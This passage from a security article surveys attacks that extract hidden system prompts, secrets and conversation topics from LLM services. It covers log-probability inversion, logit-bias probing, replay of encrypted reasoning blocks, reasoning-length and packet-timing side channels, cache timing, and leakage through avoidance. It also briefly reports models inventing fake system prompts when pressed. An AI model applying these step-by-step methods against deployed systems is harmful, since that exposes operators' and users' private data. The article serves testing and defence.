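Most of these leaks are ordinary web security problems. Developers were leaving source maps in packages and passwords in page code long before language models existed, and a competent web security tester would look for both. Cornelißen recommends checking for chatbot instructions while reviewing a website's scripts for API keys. The identifiers from which Quarkslab's testers recognized the framework were also an ordinary kind of leak.

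But the tools that find the ordinary leaks can easily miss the new ones. A scanner can recognise many API keys because they have a fixed prefix or look like random characters. The instruction about regulators was an English sentence on a page full of them, so no such pattern would have caught it. The insurer could keep a list of canaries and distinctive phrases from its prompts, and search every page and package for them before release. The search also has to cover the streamed events of a live conversation, since a retrieved staff note enters the hidden context only after a member asks a question.

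Language models also give companies a reason to write in plain words what they would previously have put into code or staff training. An outsider who found a fragment of that code might not have understood it, but anyone who opened the source of WhatsApp's help page could read what the company wanted its chatbot to leave out.

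## What do the extra fields in an API response reveal?

When the insurer's assistant answers a member, the insurer's server gets the text from the API of the company that runs the model. The API returns it in a structured response with many other fields. The insurer needs some of these fields, for example to check its bill, but if its server forwards the whole response, the member's browser receives all of them.

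### A sample response

Suppose a member asks whether a person will review their claim, which is what the $2,000 rule in the system prompt decides. This invented response takes its output-token counts from a sample in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*:

| Field | Value | What the member may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss how we review claims. Is there anything else I can help with?" | What the insurer intended |
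| Log probabilities for the first word | "I'm" −0.02, "Yes" −4.6, "No" −7.9 | The model was closer to answering yes than no |
| Input tokens | 6,412 | The hidden context is about 6,400 tokens long |
| Output tokens | 148, including 128 for reasoning | Most of the output was hidden reasoning |
| Finish reason | stop | The model ended the reply itself, and no filter cut it off |
| Backend fingerprint | fp_7a1e | Whether the setup has changed since the last request |
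| Opaque reasoning | 900 random-looking characters | Roughly how long the reasoning was, and its content if anyone can decrypt it |

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer reference page, lists every field here except the opaque reasoning, and marks the backend fingerprint as deprecated. But a single response from a GPT-6 model wouldn't contain every field. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

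Anthropic and Google also report how many tokens a model used for reasoning, and return the reasoning in a form customers can't read. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) examined these fields at all three companies in July.

The input-token count is the easiest field to exploit. A member who could see only error messages needed up to 17 tries to measure the hidden context. A member who can see the token count only has to subtract the length of their own message. OpenAI's reference page happens to include two samples that illustrate this. Both send the message "Hello!", but only one includes the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The input-token count is 19 with the instruction and 9 without it. The samples name different models, but ten tokens is about right for a five-word instruction and the markers around it.

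The finish reason usually reveals little, but OpenAI's API returns a special value when a content filter has removed part of a reply. Anyone who sees that value learns that the filter exists and can look for the wording that triggers it. Cache-hit counts in the same response can reveal something about earlier requests.

### Log probabilities depend on the hidden prompt

The probability of each token depends on everything in the model's context. If θ is again the hidden context, x the user's message and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ the reply so far, the API reports

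log p(tᵢ | θ, x, t₁, ..., tᵢ₋₁)

A change to θ can change a token's log probability even when it doesn't change the reply. In one of OpenAI's samples, a model answers "Hello!" with a greeting. The first token, "Hello", has a log probability of −0.317 (a probability of about 73%), while "Hi" has −1.319 (about 27%). An instruction to be formal would presumably change that split, but someone who saw only the text would have to send the same message many times to estimate it.

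This matters most when the model refuses to answer. In the insurer's response, "Yes" has a probability of about 1% and "No" about 0.04%, so the member will almost always see the refusal. But "Yes" is still about 27 times as likely as "No". If the member asks about several amounts and the more likely answer switches somewhere around $2,000, they have found the rule even though the assistant refused every time. The refusal may also hide any such difference, so a tester should run the paired test on the log probabilities as well as on the text.

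### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

An attacker can also train a second model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the first model's outputs, which researchers call language model inversion. When Li and colleagues tried to infer prompts from ordinary answers, they recovered less than 5% of the key terms. Next-token probabilities contain much more information than answers do, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient way to use them.

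Their method works like this:

1. For each new token, the target model computes a list of D numbers, called the hidden state h. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary: ℓ = Wh.
2. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so that log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). The sum is the same for every token. Subtracting one log probability from another therefore cancels it and leaves a difference between two logits.
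3. All V logits depend on only D numbers. The attacker can therefore recover h, up to a fixed linear transformation, from about D + 1 log probabilities. For OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means roughly 4,600 values instead of 100,277.
4. The attacker does the same for the next 15 or more tokens of the reply, because some parts of the prompt affect only later words.
5. Beforehand, the attacker has run a large number of known prompts through the target and trained a second model, the inverter, to reproduce each prompt from the recovered hidden states. Nazir and colleagues used two million prompts.
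6. The inverter then receives the hidden states from an unknown prompt and writes its best guess.

Earlier work on log probabilities used only the first token of the reply, since storing all V values for every token was too expensive. The table shows how often each approach recovered the whole prompt exactly:

| Target model | Prompts | Best earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
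| Llama 2 Chat | Similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Conversations | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 without chat training | Conversations | 64.5% | 35.4% |

In the last row, asking for the prompt worked better than inversion. Models without chat training tend to repeat their context anyway. Newer chat training also seems to make inversion harder, since a slightly weaker version of the attack recovered 32.6% of the first kind of prompt from Llama 3 Instruct.

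All of these were user prompts. An operator will care more about system prompts, where the results were much weaker. Nazir and colleagues scored guesses from 0 to 100 by how many tokens they had in common with the real prompt. Guesses scored 89 on ordinary prompts, but 38 and 34 on system prompts from two public collections. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised those scores to 51 and 44. An attacker might learn what such a system prompt is about, but couldn't rely on getting its text.

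Training the inverter is another obstacle. Collecting 16 hidden states for each of two million prompts from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 150 billion log probabilities. An inverter trained on one model also works badly on others. When Nazir and colleagues moved theirs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version, its score fell from 84 to 47. The attack is more practical against an application built on a model with public weights, because the attacker can do all the training on their own copy and needs the application only for the final step.

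### Finding a probability that the API doesn't report

OpenAI's API lists no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position, far fewer than inversion needs. But the API also has a setting called logit bias, which lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to any token's logit. It is meant for tasks such as banning a word, but an attacker can also use it to recover the missing probabilities, as long as the model always picks the token with the highest score.

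Suppose "Hello" is the likeliest first token, with a log probability of −0.32, and the tester wants the value for "Claim", which isn't on the list. The tester adds a bias β to "Claim" and looks for the smallest β that makes the model pick it. At that point the two scores are equal, so

log p(Claim) = log p(Hello) − β

Nazir and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign, which would make the unlisted token more likely than the top one.

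The tester can find β with the same halving search that finds the bank's transaction limit. They try a smaller bias when the model outputs "Claim" and a larger one when it outputs "Hello". If β lies between 0 and 40, 12 queries are enough to find it to within 0.01, because the range contains 4,000 steps of that size and 2¹² is 4,096. If the search ends at 13.37, the log probability of "Claim" is −13.69, or about 1 in 880,000.

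This works even if the API reports only one log probability. If it reports none, the tester still learns the gap between the two tokens, which may be all they need. Testers should therefore check what an application accepts as well as what it returns. Most chat windows have no setting for logit bias, but if the insurer's server passes every parameter it receives to the model's API, a member could add the bias to the request with the browser's developer tools.

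### Recovering the model's structure

An attacker can use the same mathematics to find the width of the model's hidden state, which AI companies often keep secret. If they collect the logits for many different prompts and arrange them as the columns of a table, every column after the first D will be a linear combination of earlier ones, where D is the width.

Two papers published attacks of this kind in 2024. *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information*, by Finlayson and colleagues, is the source of the figure of roughly 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Stealing part of a production language model*, by Carlini and colleagues, also recovers information about the final matrix W and shows how to find the differences between logits without any reported log probabilities.

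These attacks no longer work on many models. Nazir and colleagues report that some providers have withdrawn logit bias. OpenAI still lists it in its reference but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. When a model is reasoning, OpenAI no longer supports log probabilities or temperature, the setting developers use to make a model always pick its most likely token. Without that setting, an attacker would have to repeat queries at each step of the search. *Using GPT-6* doesn't give security as the reason for dropping them, so OpenAI may have had another reason.

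Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so even a complete set of log probabilities reveals only the differences between logits, and one number per prompt stays hidden. Later research on open models recovered that number from rounding errors (Chen and Gong, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, October 2026).

In their example, two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one case, and 29.875 and 27.875 in the other. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The tester adds 2 to the higher logit and 4 + 3 · 2⁻²¹ to the lower one. In exact arithmetic, the second token would then win by only 3 · 2⁻²¹ in both cases.

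But computers store such numbers with limited precision, and the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. In the first case, the sums reach 32, where the spacing is too coarse to record the tiny excess, so both scores round to 32 and the tie can go to the first token. In the second case, the sums stay just below 32, where the spacing is fine enough to record the excess, so the second token is chosen. The chosen token therefore reveals which pair of logits the model had.

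Chen and Gong prove that an attacker who already knows the approximate range can recover two logits exactly with at most 52 queries. They also tested a version of the attack that tries more than one range. On each of three widely used programs for running models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), it recovered the right values for all 128 inputs, averaging about 119 queries per input. They also reconstructed the whole final matrix of a tiny model with 260,000 parameters, up to a change of coordinates, using between 1.4 and 2.7 million token choices.

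The attack needs conditions that a commercial API may not offer. The model must always pick the token with the highest score, and the logits must stay exactly the same from one query to the next. On one small model, changing how many requests the software processed together altered the last digits of the logits. The main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters on servers the researchers controlled, and they had used the model's private scores to help set the ranges.

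The leak is also minor for most operators. It helps someone who wants to copy part of a model, but nobody has shown that the extra number reveals anything about a user's data or a system prompt. A simple fix is to subtract the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias. This removed all 2,578 differences that Chen and Gong had found in a controlled test and didn't change the chosen token in any of 9,216 trials with random biases.

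### What the length of the reasoning reveals

Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the API bills for this text but doesn't show it, and that the response gives the exact number of reasoning tokens. That number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

The token count reveals roughly how much work the model did, which can depend on a secret. Suppose a member asks about two similar claims, one of which is under investigation. The assistant gives the same polite answer both times, but it may reason for longer about the investigated claim because it has to work out what it is allowed to say. The length of the reasoning also varies by chance, but the member can average out that variation by repeating the question.

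An attacker can make the difference much larger. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested this in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Green put a secret number in a system prompt, with strict instructions never to reveal it to the user. Green's request then made the model do a short calculation in its reasoning if a certain bit of the secret was 0, and a very long one if it was 1. The visible reply was the same either way, so the model never broke its instructions. Green ran 80 trials, ten for each of the eight bits, and could tell the 0s from the 1s by the length of the reasoning. The time until the reply arrived gave a similar signal.

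A 40-character key with 64 possible values for each character contains 240 bits. At ten trials per bit, an attacker would need 2,400 requests to read it, which many applications would allow over a few days.

Green planted the secret and designed a calculation the post calls "absurd" to get a clear signal, so the test shows that the leak is possible but doesn't measure how common it is in real applications. OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the result, and Green's scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. That leaves operators to deal with the problem, and they can at least stop forwarding the token count.

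Green also hoped to read the AI companies' own system prompts in this way, but concluded that GPT-5 models and Claude don't have one when a developer calls them through the API. Both readily generated fake ones when pressed. This supports the suspicion that some of the 41 models from which Zheng and colleagues reported extracting a system prompt didn't have one.

### Encrypted reasoning that others could read

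AI companies hide their models' reasoning partly because competitors could train on it, and partly because it may contain things that the answer leaves out. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. OpenAI can keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only an identifier for it. For customers who don't want OpenAI to store anything, the API can instead send the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software returns the encrypted reasoning with the next message, and OpenAI decrypts it for the model.

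The block looks like random characters, and altering it produces an error. But it gets longer when the model reasons for longer, so an operator who hides the token count and forwards the block still reveals roughly how much the model reasoned.

In May, Green found a more serious weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a block from a different conversation, or from a different customer's account. In one experiment, Green took a block produced when a model had reasoned about a social security number and supplied it to a new conversation on another account. The model mentioned the number without being asked. Green couldn't get models to do this reliably. In August, Green added a note that other researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

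Those researchers, Panfilov and colleagues, didn't need to break the encryption. A company's models have to read a block to use it, and the companies let any customer submit any block, often to a different model from the one that wrote it. Anyone with a copy of a block could therefore submit it to a model that would repeat its contents. The protection depended on the model least likely to refuse, out of all those that accepted the block. Anthropic's Fable 5 was an exception, because no other Claude model the researchers tested could use its blocks.

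This mattered because developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, for example to let others check their results. They can remove passwords from the visible text, but they can't read the encrypted blocks to check for more. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks.

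Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but because a session has many blocks, 4.9% of the sessions did. Some of the information belonged to fictional people whom researchers had invented for tests. The 704 private items in real users' sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses and 36 postal addresses. Of the 704 items, 64 didn't appear anywhere in the visible conversation. The user may have deleted them before publishing, or the model may have taken them from its memory of earlier sessions.

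A common cause was a user asking the agent to remove secrets from a project before publishing it. The model listed those secrets in its reasoning to identify what to remove, and the user then published the cleaned project along with that list in encrypted form.

Nobody outside the companies has the original reasoning, so the researchers couldn't check the recovered text directly. Instead, they compared its length with the reasoning-token count for 120 programming problems, and the two mostly agreed. This is good evidence that the text was complete, though not that every character was right. The token count, a harmless-looking field in the response, therefore helped to confirm a leak through another field. The totals for private and harmless material are approximate because a language model did the sorting.

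The APIs also return a readable summary of the reasoning, but it is a poor guide to what a block contains. In one case, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working through a geometry problem step by step, but in the recovered reasoning the model began by recognising the problem from a competition and stating the answer. A developer who read only the summaries could easily miss a password in a block.

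Panfilov and colleagues informed the three AI companies before publishing. All three acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. But a model can still repeat what it reads, which is also the underlying problem with system prompts. Developers should delete these blocks before sharing a session, and anyone who has already published some should cancel every key the agent could have read.

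## What can be inferred from timing and packet sizes?

When a member uses the insurer's assistant in a café, the person who runs the Wi-Fi can't read the conversation, because the browser and the server encrypt it. But they can record the size and time of every packet, and learn about the conversation from those. An internet provider or a government can do the same on a larger scale. An adversary who is a customer of the same AI company can also learn about other people's conversations without watching their traffic, by sending requests and timing the replies.

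### What encryption leaves visible

Browsers normally encrypt traffic with a protocol called TLS, which hides the content of a message but not its length:

encrypted size = original size + a small constant

TLS doesn't hide when the server sends each packet. A chat assistant leaks a lot of information through this timing because it streams its replies, often sending each token as soon as it is ready.

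Suppose each packet carries one token and 100 bytes of overhead, and an eavesdropper records packets of 101, 105 and 102 bytes. The eavesdropper can find out the overhead by using the service and inspecting their own packets. Subtracting it leaves tokens of 1, 5 and 2 characters, since a character of plain English takes one byte. A token usually includes the space before the word, so these three could be "I have a", "I need a" or "I want a".

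Weighing up such candidates was the hard part of an attack that Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, demonstrated on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. There are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ... and a ..." with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one. But assistants tend to open with stock phrases, and each sentence limits what the next is likely to be about. The researchers therefore treated the problem as translation, from lengths into English:

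1. They took the first reply from each of about 570,000 public chatbot conversations and calculated the length of every token.
2. They split each reply at the one-character tokens. These are almost always punctuation, because even the word "a" brings a space with it.
3. They trained one language model to guess a reply's opening segment from its lengths, and another to guess each later segment from its lengths and the segment before.
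4. For a new reply, the models made several guesses at each segment, and the researchers kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

For GPT-4's replies, 54.5% of the guesses at the opening segment were close enough in meaning to count as successes, and 28.9% were nearly identical to the original. For whole replies, the figures were 38% and 5.5%. The standard for success was low. One guess counted as a success despite having sleep patterns in place of liver function in a warning about alcohol's effects.

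### Whisper Leak and the rare topic

An eavesdropper may be able to identify a conversation's topic without reading its words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to detect whether a conversation was about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

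McDonald and Bar Or say that the classifiers scored above 98% on this mixture for 17 of the 28 models, where 100% means perfect separation, although only 13 of the scores they list reach 98%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the classifiers scored 100% using sizes alone and at most 64% using timing alone.

But almost half of those conversations were about money laundering, and in real traffic hardly any would be. Let r be the share of target conversations that a classifier catches (its recall), f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, and N the number of other conversations for each target. The share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic is its precision:

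precision = r / (r + N · f)

A classifier might catch 90% of conversations about a target topic and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If half of all conversations are about the topic, about 99% of the flagged ones will be too. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about the topic, fewer than 1% of the flagged ones will be about it. A government using the classifier would then have more than a hundred innocent people to investigate for every real case. For mass surveillance, precision on a rare topic therefore matters much more than the score on a balanced test.

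McDonald and Bar Or projected the precision for a ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models, it was 100% at a recall of 20%, and for eight of those it stayed at 100% at a recall of 50%. For the other 11, it was below 5% at a recall of 10%. A recall of 20% still exposes one in five conversations on the topic. Someone who returns to the topic is also more likely to be detected. If each conversation has an independent 5% chance of detection, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will be detected.

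The 100% figures are fragile. For four of the models, projected precision drops from 100% at a recall of 20% to 10.5% at a recall of 50%. A single false alarm would explain the drop if the test contained about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One in 2,340 is about 4.27 in 10,000, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5%. So 100% seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on a couple of thousand unrelated questions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 would also probably raise none on that test, yet at a recall of 20% only 9% of the conversations it flagged would be about the topic.

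McDonald and Bar Or warn that these are extrapolations. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, repeats the warning but also says that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about a sensitive topic. The experiment doesn't establish that, because random Quora questions include few near misses, such as a bank employee asking about reporting rules, and the study covered only one topic. On the other hand, a real eavesdropper could collect much more training data, and more data improved the attack on the one model where the researchers tested this.

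### NetEcho and the colleague on the same network

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025), published shortly before Whisper Leak, tried to recover whole conversations, including the user's question. The eavesdropper uses the same application as the victim, as a colleague might, and can send it thousands of questions to see what traffic each one produces.

Besides token lengths, the attack uses the number of tokens that arrive together. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens at once and keeps those that the main model accepts. The number accepted depends on the text, so the timing of the packets does too. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that identified users' queries from such patterns with over 90% accuracy.

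Zhang and colleagues tested six set-ups: DeepSeek's chatbot and its API, GPT-4o's API and a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and two systems they ran themselves with the open model Qwen3-32B. They used medical questionnaires and contract clauses, with ten topics in each collection, and recorded 5,000 to 10,000 conversations to train a classifier. The classifier identified the topic of a new conversation in 73% to 98% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

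To recover the text, the attacker finds recorded conversations with similar traffic and gives them to a language model as examples. The model writes a reply on the same subject, using only tokens that fit the observed lengths. A second model generates questions that could have led to that reply. The attacker sends these questions to the application, keeps the ones whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

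The reported success rate averages 95%, at a cost of about $55 for 1,200 conversations. Here too, success only requires a similarity of 50%. On the medical data, the attack's starting prompts already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victim's, because they came from the same questionnaire. The recovered prompts scored between 0.94 and 0.96, so the attack added almost nothing. The contract clauses are a better test, and on those the character-by-character similarity of the replies rose from 0.42 to between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the set-up. The weakest result was for GPT-4o's API, which usually put two tokens in each packet.

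Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on 80,000 conversations about 100 kinds of contract clause, some far less common than others. It still succeeded with 97.9% of conversations through the chatbot and 87.6% through the API. But every conversation was about one of those 100 kinds of clause, with no unrelated traffic that the attack could mistake for a target, so the test doesn't give a precision to compare with Whisper Leak's.

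*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Using only the traffic of replies, its classifiers identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as writing code or summarising, 67.4% of the time. For teams of AI agents, they were right about 85% of the time in identifying which of ten kinds of task the team was doing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, they were right in 66.5% to 78% of cases, depending on how the agents were organised.

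An eavesdropper watching the insurer's assistant could realistically work from a known list of topics, though someone monitoring a whole country could not. Almost everyone who uses the assistant is asking about a claim or their cover, and the eavesdropper may only want to know which treatment they are asking about.

### What a fast reply reveals

An attacker can exploit prompt caching by timing the replies to their own prompts. Caching reuses stored work from an earlier prompt, so the reply starts sooner. This works only if the new prompt begins with the same text as the earlier one, but the two can end differently.

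If different customers share a cache, a company that suspects a rival of uploading a certain contract can test this by sending the opening pages itself. A fast reply suggests that somebody has sent them recently. Only the first attempt is informative, because the company's own request puts the text in the cache.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for caching shared between accounts (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). From one account, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. From a second account, they then sent prompts that matched the first 95% of each one, and measured the wait for the first token. They compared 250 of these waits with 250 for entirely new prompts, and only concluded that a provider was caching if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

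Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared a cache only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said. Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the audit came out.

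The audit shows that an outsider could test for a long text they already had. Reading an unknown prompt one token at a time is much harder. Gu and colleagues couldn't do it because they couldn't reliably detect whether one more token matched, and a single wrong guess would ruin every later one. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes three published attacks that do recover text step by step, but they assume the attacker can clear the cache between guesses.

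Some APIs also report how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache, so the adversary doesn't need to time anything. DeepSeek's API did this during the audit. Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times between cached and uncached prompts, so only the token count revealed whether a prompt was in the cache. The count revealed nothing about other users' prompts because DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user.

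The insurer can't assume the same protection. All its members' questions reach the AI company through the insurer's account, so a separate cache for each organisation still puts every member in the same one. If the insurer forwards the cache-hit count, a member could find out whether another member had recently sent a particular letter, provided the text before it was the same for both. A tester can check this by sending a long document from one member's account, then sending it from another's and looking at the count and the wait.

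### Countermeasures and their costs

The table uses McDonald and Bar Or's score for Whisper Leak, where lower is better for the user. The scores are for GPT-4o mini, which was among the hardest models to protect.

| Countermeasure | Cost | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Padding each packet with random text | More data, and an extra field that some software may not expect | The score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% (McDonald and Bar Or) |
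| Batching five tokens in each packet | Text appears in bursts | The score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% (McDonald and Bar Or) |
| Sending fake packets | Two to three times the traffic | The score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% (McDonald and Bar Or) |
| Adding random delays | Slower replies | No direct test, but removing the timing measurements only lowered accuracy on kinds of request from 67.4% to 60.1% (Pouryousef and colleagues) |
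| Keeping separate caches | The typical wait for a first token was about 45% longer on a mid-sized model | One customer can't get a cache hit on another's text (Yan and Zhang) |

Cloudflare adopted padding in 2024 after the researchers behind the token-length attack contacted the company, according to its *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's and Microsoft's fix adds an "obfuscation" field filled with random text of varying length.

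Microsoft says its padding reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. That could be right even though the attack's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, since a small rise in false alarms is enough to ruin precision on a rare topic. Judging the claim requires the precision at 10,000 to one for padded traffic, which McDonald and Bar Or don't give.

Batching worked better on most of the other models in their simulation, where sending five tokens per packet removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack's projected precision against them was still 100% at a recall of 20%. Against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 at a time, the projected precision was 0.4% or lower. Fake packets also have to be numerous to be effective. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, adding up to 20% more packets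 made little difference on average, but adding as many fake packets as real ones cut the accuracy of topic identification to between 12% and 39%.

An operator can also turn streaming off and send each reply in one piece. The user then has to wait for the whole reply, and an eavesdropper can still see its total size and how long it took. Microsoft suggests that worried users turn streaming off, use a VPN, and avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust.

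How much separate caches reduce performance depends on what customers send. Gu and colleagues expected little loss, since two users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. But Yan and Zhang point out that many applications put the same instructions or documents before every question, and with separate caches the provider has to process them again for each customer. The provider could instead delay every cache hit until it looks like a miss. This saves computing power, but users no longer get the faster replies, which can cut their wait by up to 73%.

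Yan and Zhang propose delaying only suspicious requests. Someone reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users don't do. Their system, Mirage, counts these attempts and, after a set number, delays the whole reply so that its timing looks like a cache miss. In tests on three models, this reduced the three published attacks to little better than guessing. However, Mirage doesn't delay the first few attempts, and a company needs only one to check whether a rival has uploaded a particular contract. Separate caches would prevent both kinds of attack.

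A provider's padding may also never reach the user. When an AI company pads its API responses, the padding protects only the connection to the insurer's server, which extracts the text and streams it to the member in new packets, often one token at a time and without padding. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own chatbots. A tester who records traffic only between the insurer and the AI company could therefore conclude that the padding works, even though the member in the café has none.

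## Can an answer reveal a secret without stating it?

Each token's probability depends on the whole context, so a secret in the system prompt can shift the model's choice of words and numbers even when the question is unrelated to it. Padding packets and removing log probabilities don't change how the model writes its answer.

Models show a crude form of this, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call semantic leakage. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, they told GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and asked it to complete a sentence about his job, and it made him a school bus driver. They found the same tendency in all 13 models they tested. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the effect persists even when the two facts concern different people, as when a model is told that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food.

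An instruction to keep something secret can lead a model to reveal it by avoiding it. Suppose the insurer's system prompt contains the two-digit code 47 and tells the assistant never to reveal it. A member asks for some random two-digit numbers, and the assistant lists many of them but leaves out 47. A filter that searches for 47 finds nothing, because the clue is the missing number. If the filter also blocks any list that happens to include 47, the number will be missing even more consistently.

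With 200 truly random numbers, any given value has a 13% chance of never appearing (0.99^200), so about 13 values other than 47 would be missing too. With 1,000 numbers, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and 47 would almost certainly be the only one missing. Real models also pick some numbers more often than others, so an attacker first has to learn how often the target model normally picks each one.

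### Eight commercial models and a trained decoder

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested this on eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). They gave each model a random code of one, two, four or eight digits and told it not to reveal, hint at or encode it. When they asked for the code outright, all eight refused every time.

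The researchers then used 18 ordinary requests, such as asking for random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. For each model and code length, they drew 1,000 codes and collected ten replies per request for each code. They saw only the text of the replies. They used most of the codes to train decoders, mainly small language models that read a reply and predict the code's digits, and tested the decoders on the remaining codes. A real attacker could train decoders the same way, since anyone can write system prompts containing codes they already know.

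The decoders recovered every two-digit code in the test from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% of the codes from Opus and 44% from Gemini. The attack on Opus repeatedly asked for numbers beginning with the digits it had already worked out, and without that step the Opus figure was also 44%. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. All these figures are for the request and decoder that worked best for each model and length, so an attacker who had to choose in advance might do worse.

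Fairoze and colleagues also report leakage in bits, but they count the uncertainty that remains after the attack, so a lower number means more leakage. For a two-digit code, 6.64 bits (log₂ 100) means that the decoder learned nothing, and 0 means that it knows the code. One of their charts labels this quantity "channel capacity", which normally means the reverse. Subtracting it from 6.64 gives the amount leaked:

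| Model | Uncertainty left (bits) | Leaked (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 1.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 0.02 |

Opus has 2.06 bits left even though the decoder got all its codes right, because the score also depends on the decoder's confidence. A decoder that always ranks the right code first but gives it a probability of only 24% scores 2.06.

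The researchers think suppression, the models' avoidance of the code, causes the leak. The models that avoided the code most also tended to leak most, but this correlation mainly reflects the gap between the models that leak and those that barely do. Better evidence comes from a test in which the context contained several other numbers of the same length. The decoder could recover only the number the model had been told to protect.

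The leak also depended on how the instruction was worded. When the prompt just said to keep the code private, the decoder got 5% of Opus's digits right, which is worse than guessing. With a long, formal confidentiality policy, it got 64%. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about as much under every wording. The decoder was trained on a third wording, so it may have missed digits that leaked in a different way under the short one. But it did better on the formal policy than on the wording it was trained on (43%), which suggests that the stronger instruction did increase the leak.

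### Stories, emails and ordinary questions

Models leaked the most when asked for structured lists of numbers. No model detectably leaked two-digit codes in response to open-ended or conversational requests. That is reassuring for an insurer whose members ask about claims, but ordinary text may still leak secrets.

In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and a one-digit secret. They removed every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder using embeddings, which represent the text's meaning, still identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The length of GPT-5.4's replies was enough to identify its digit 41% of the time. Each model had only 80 test cases, but decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

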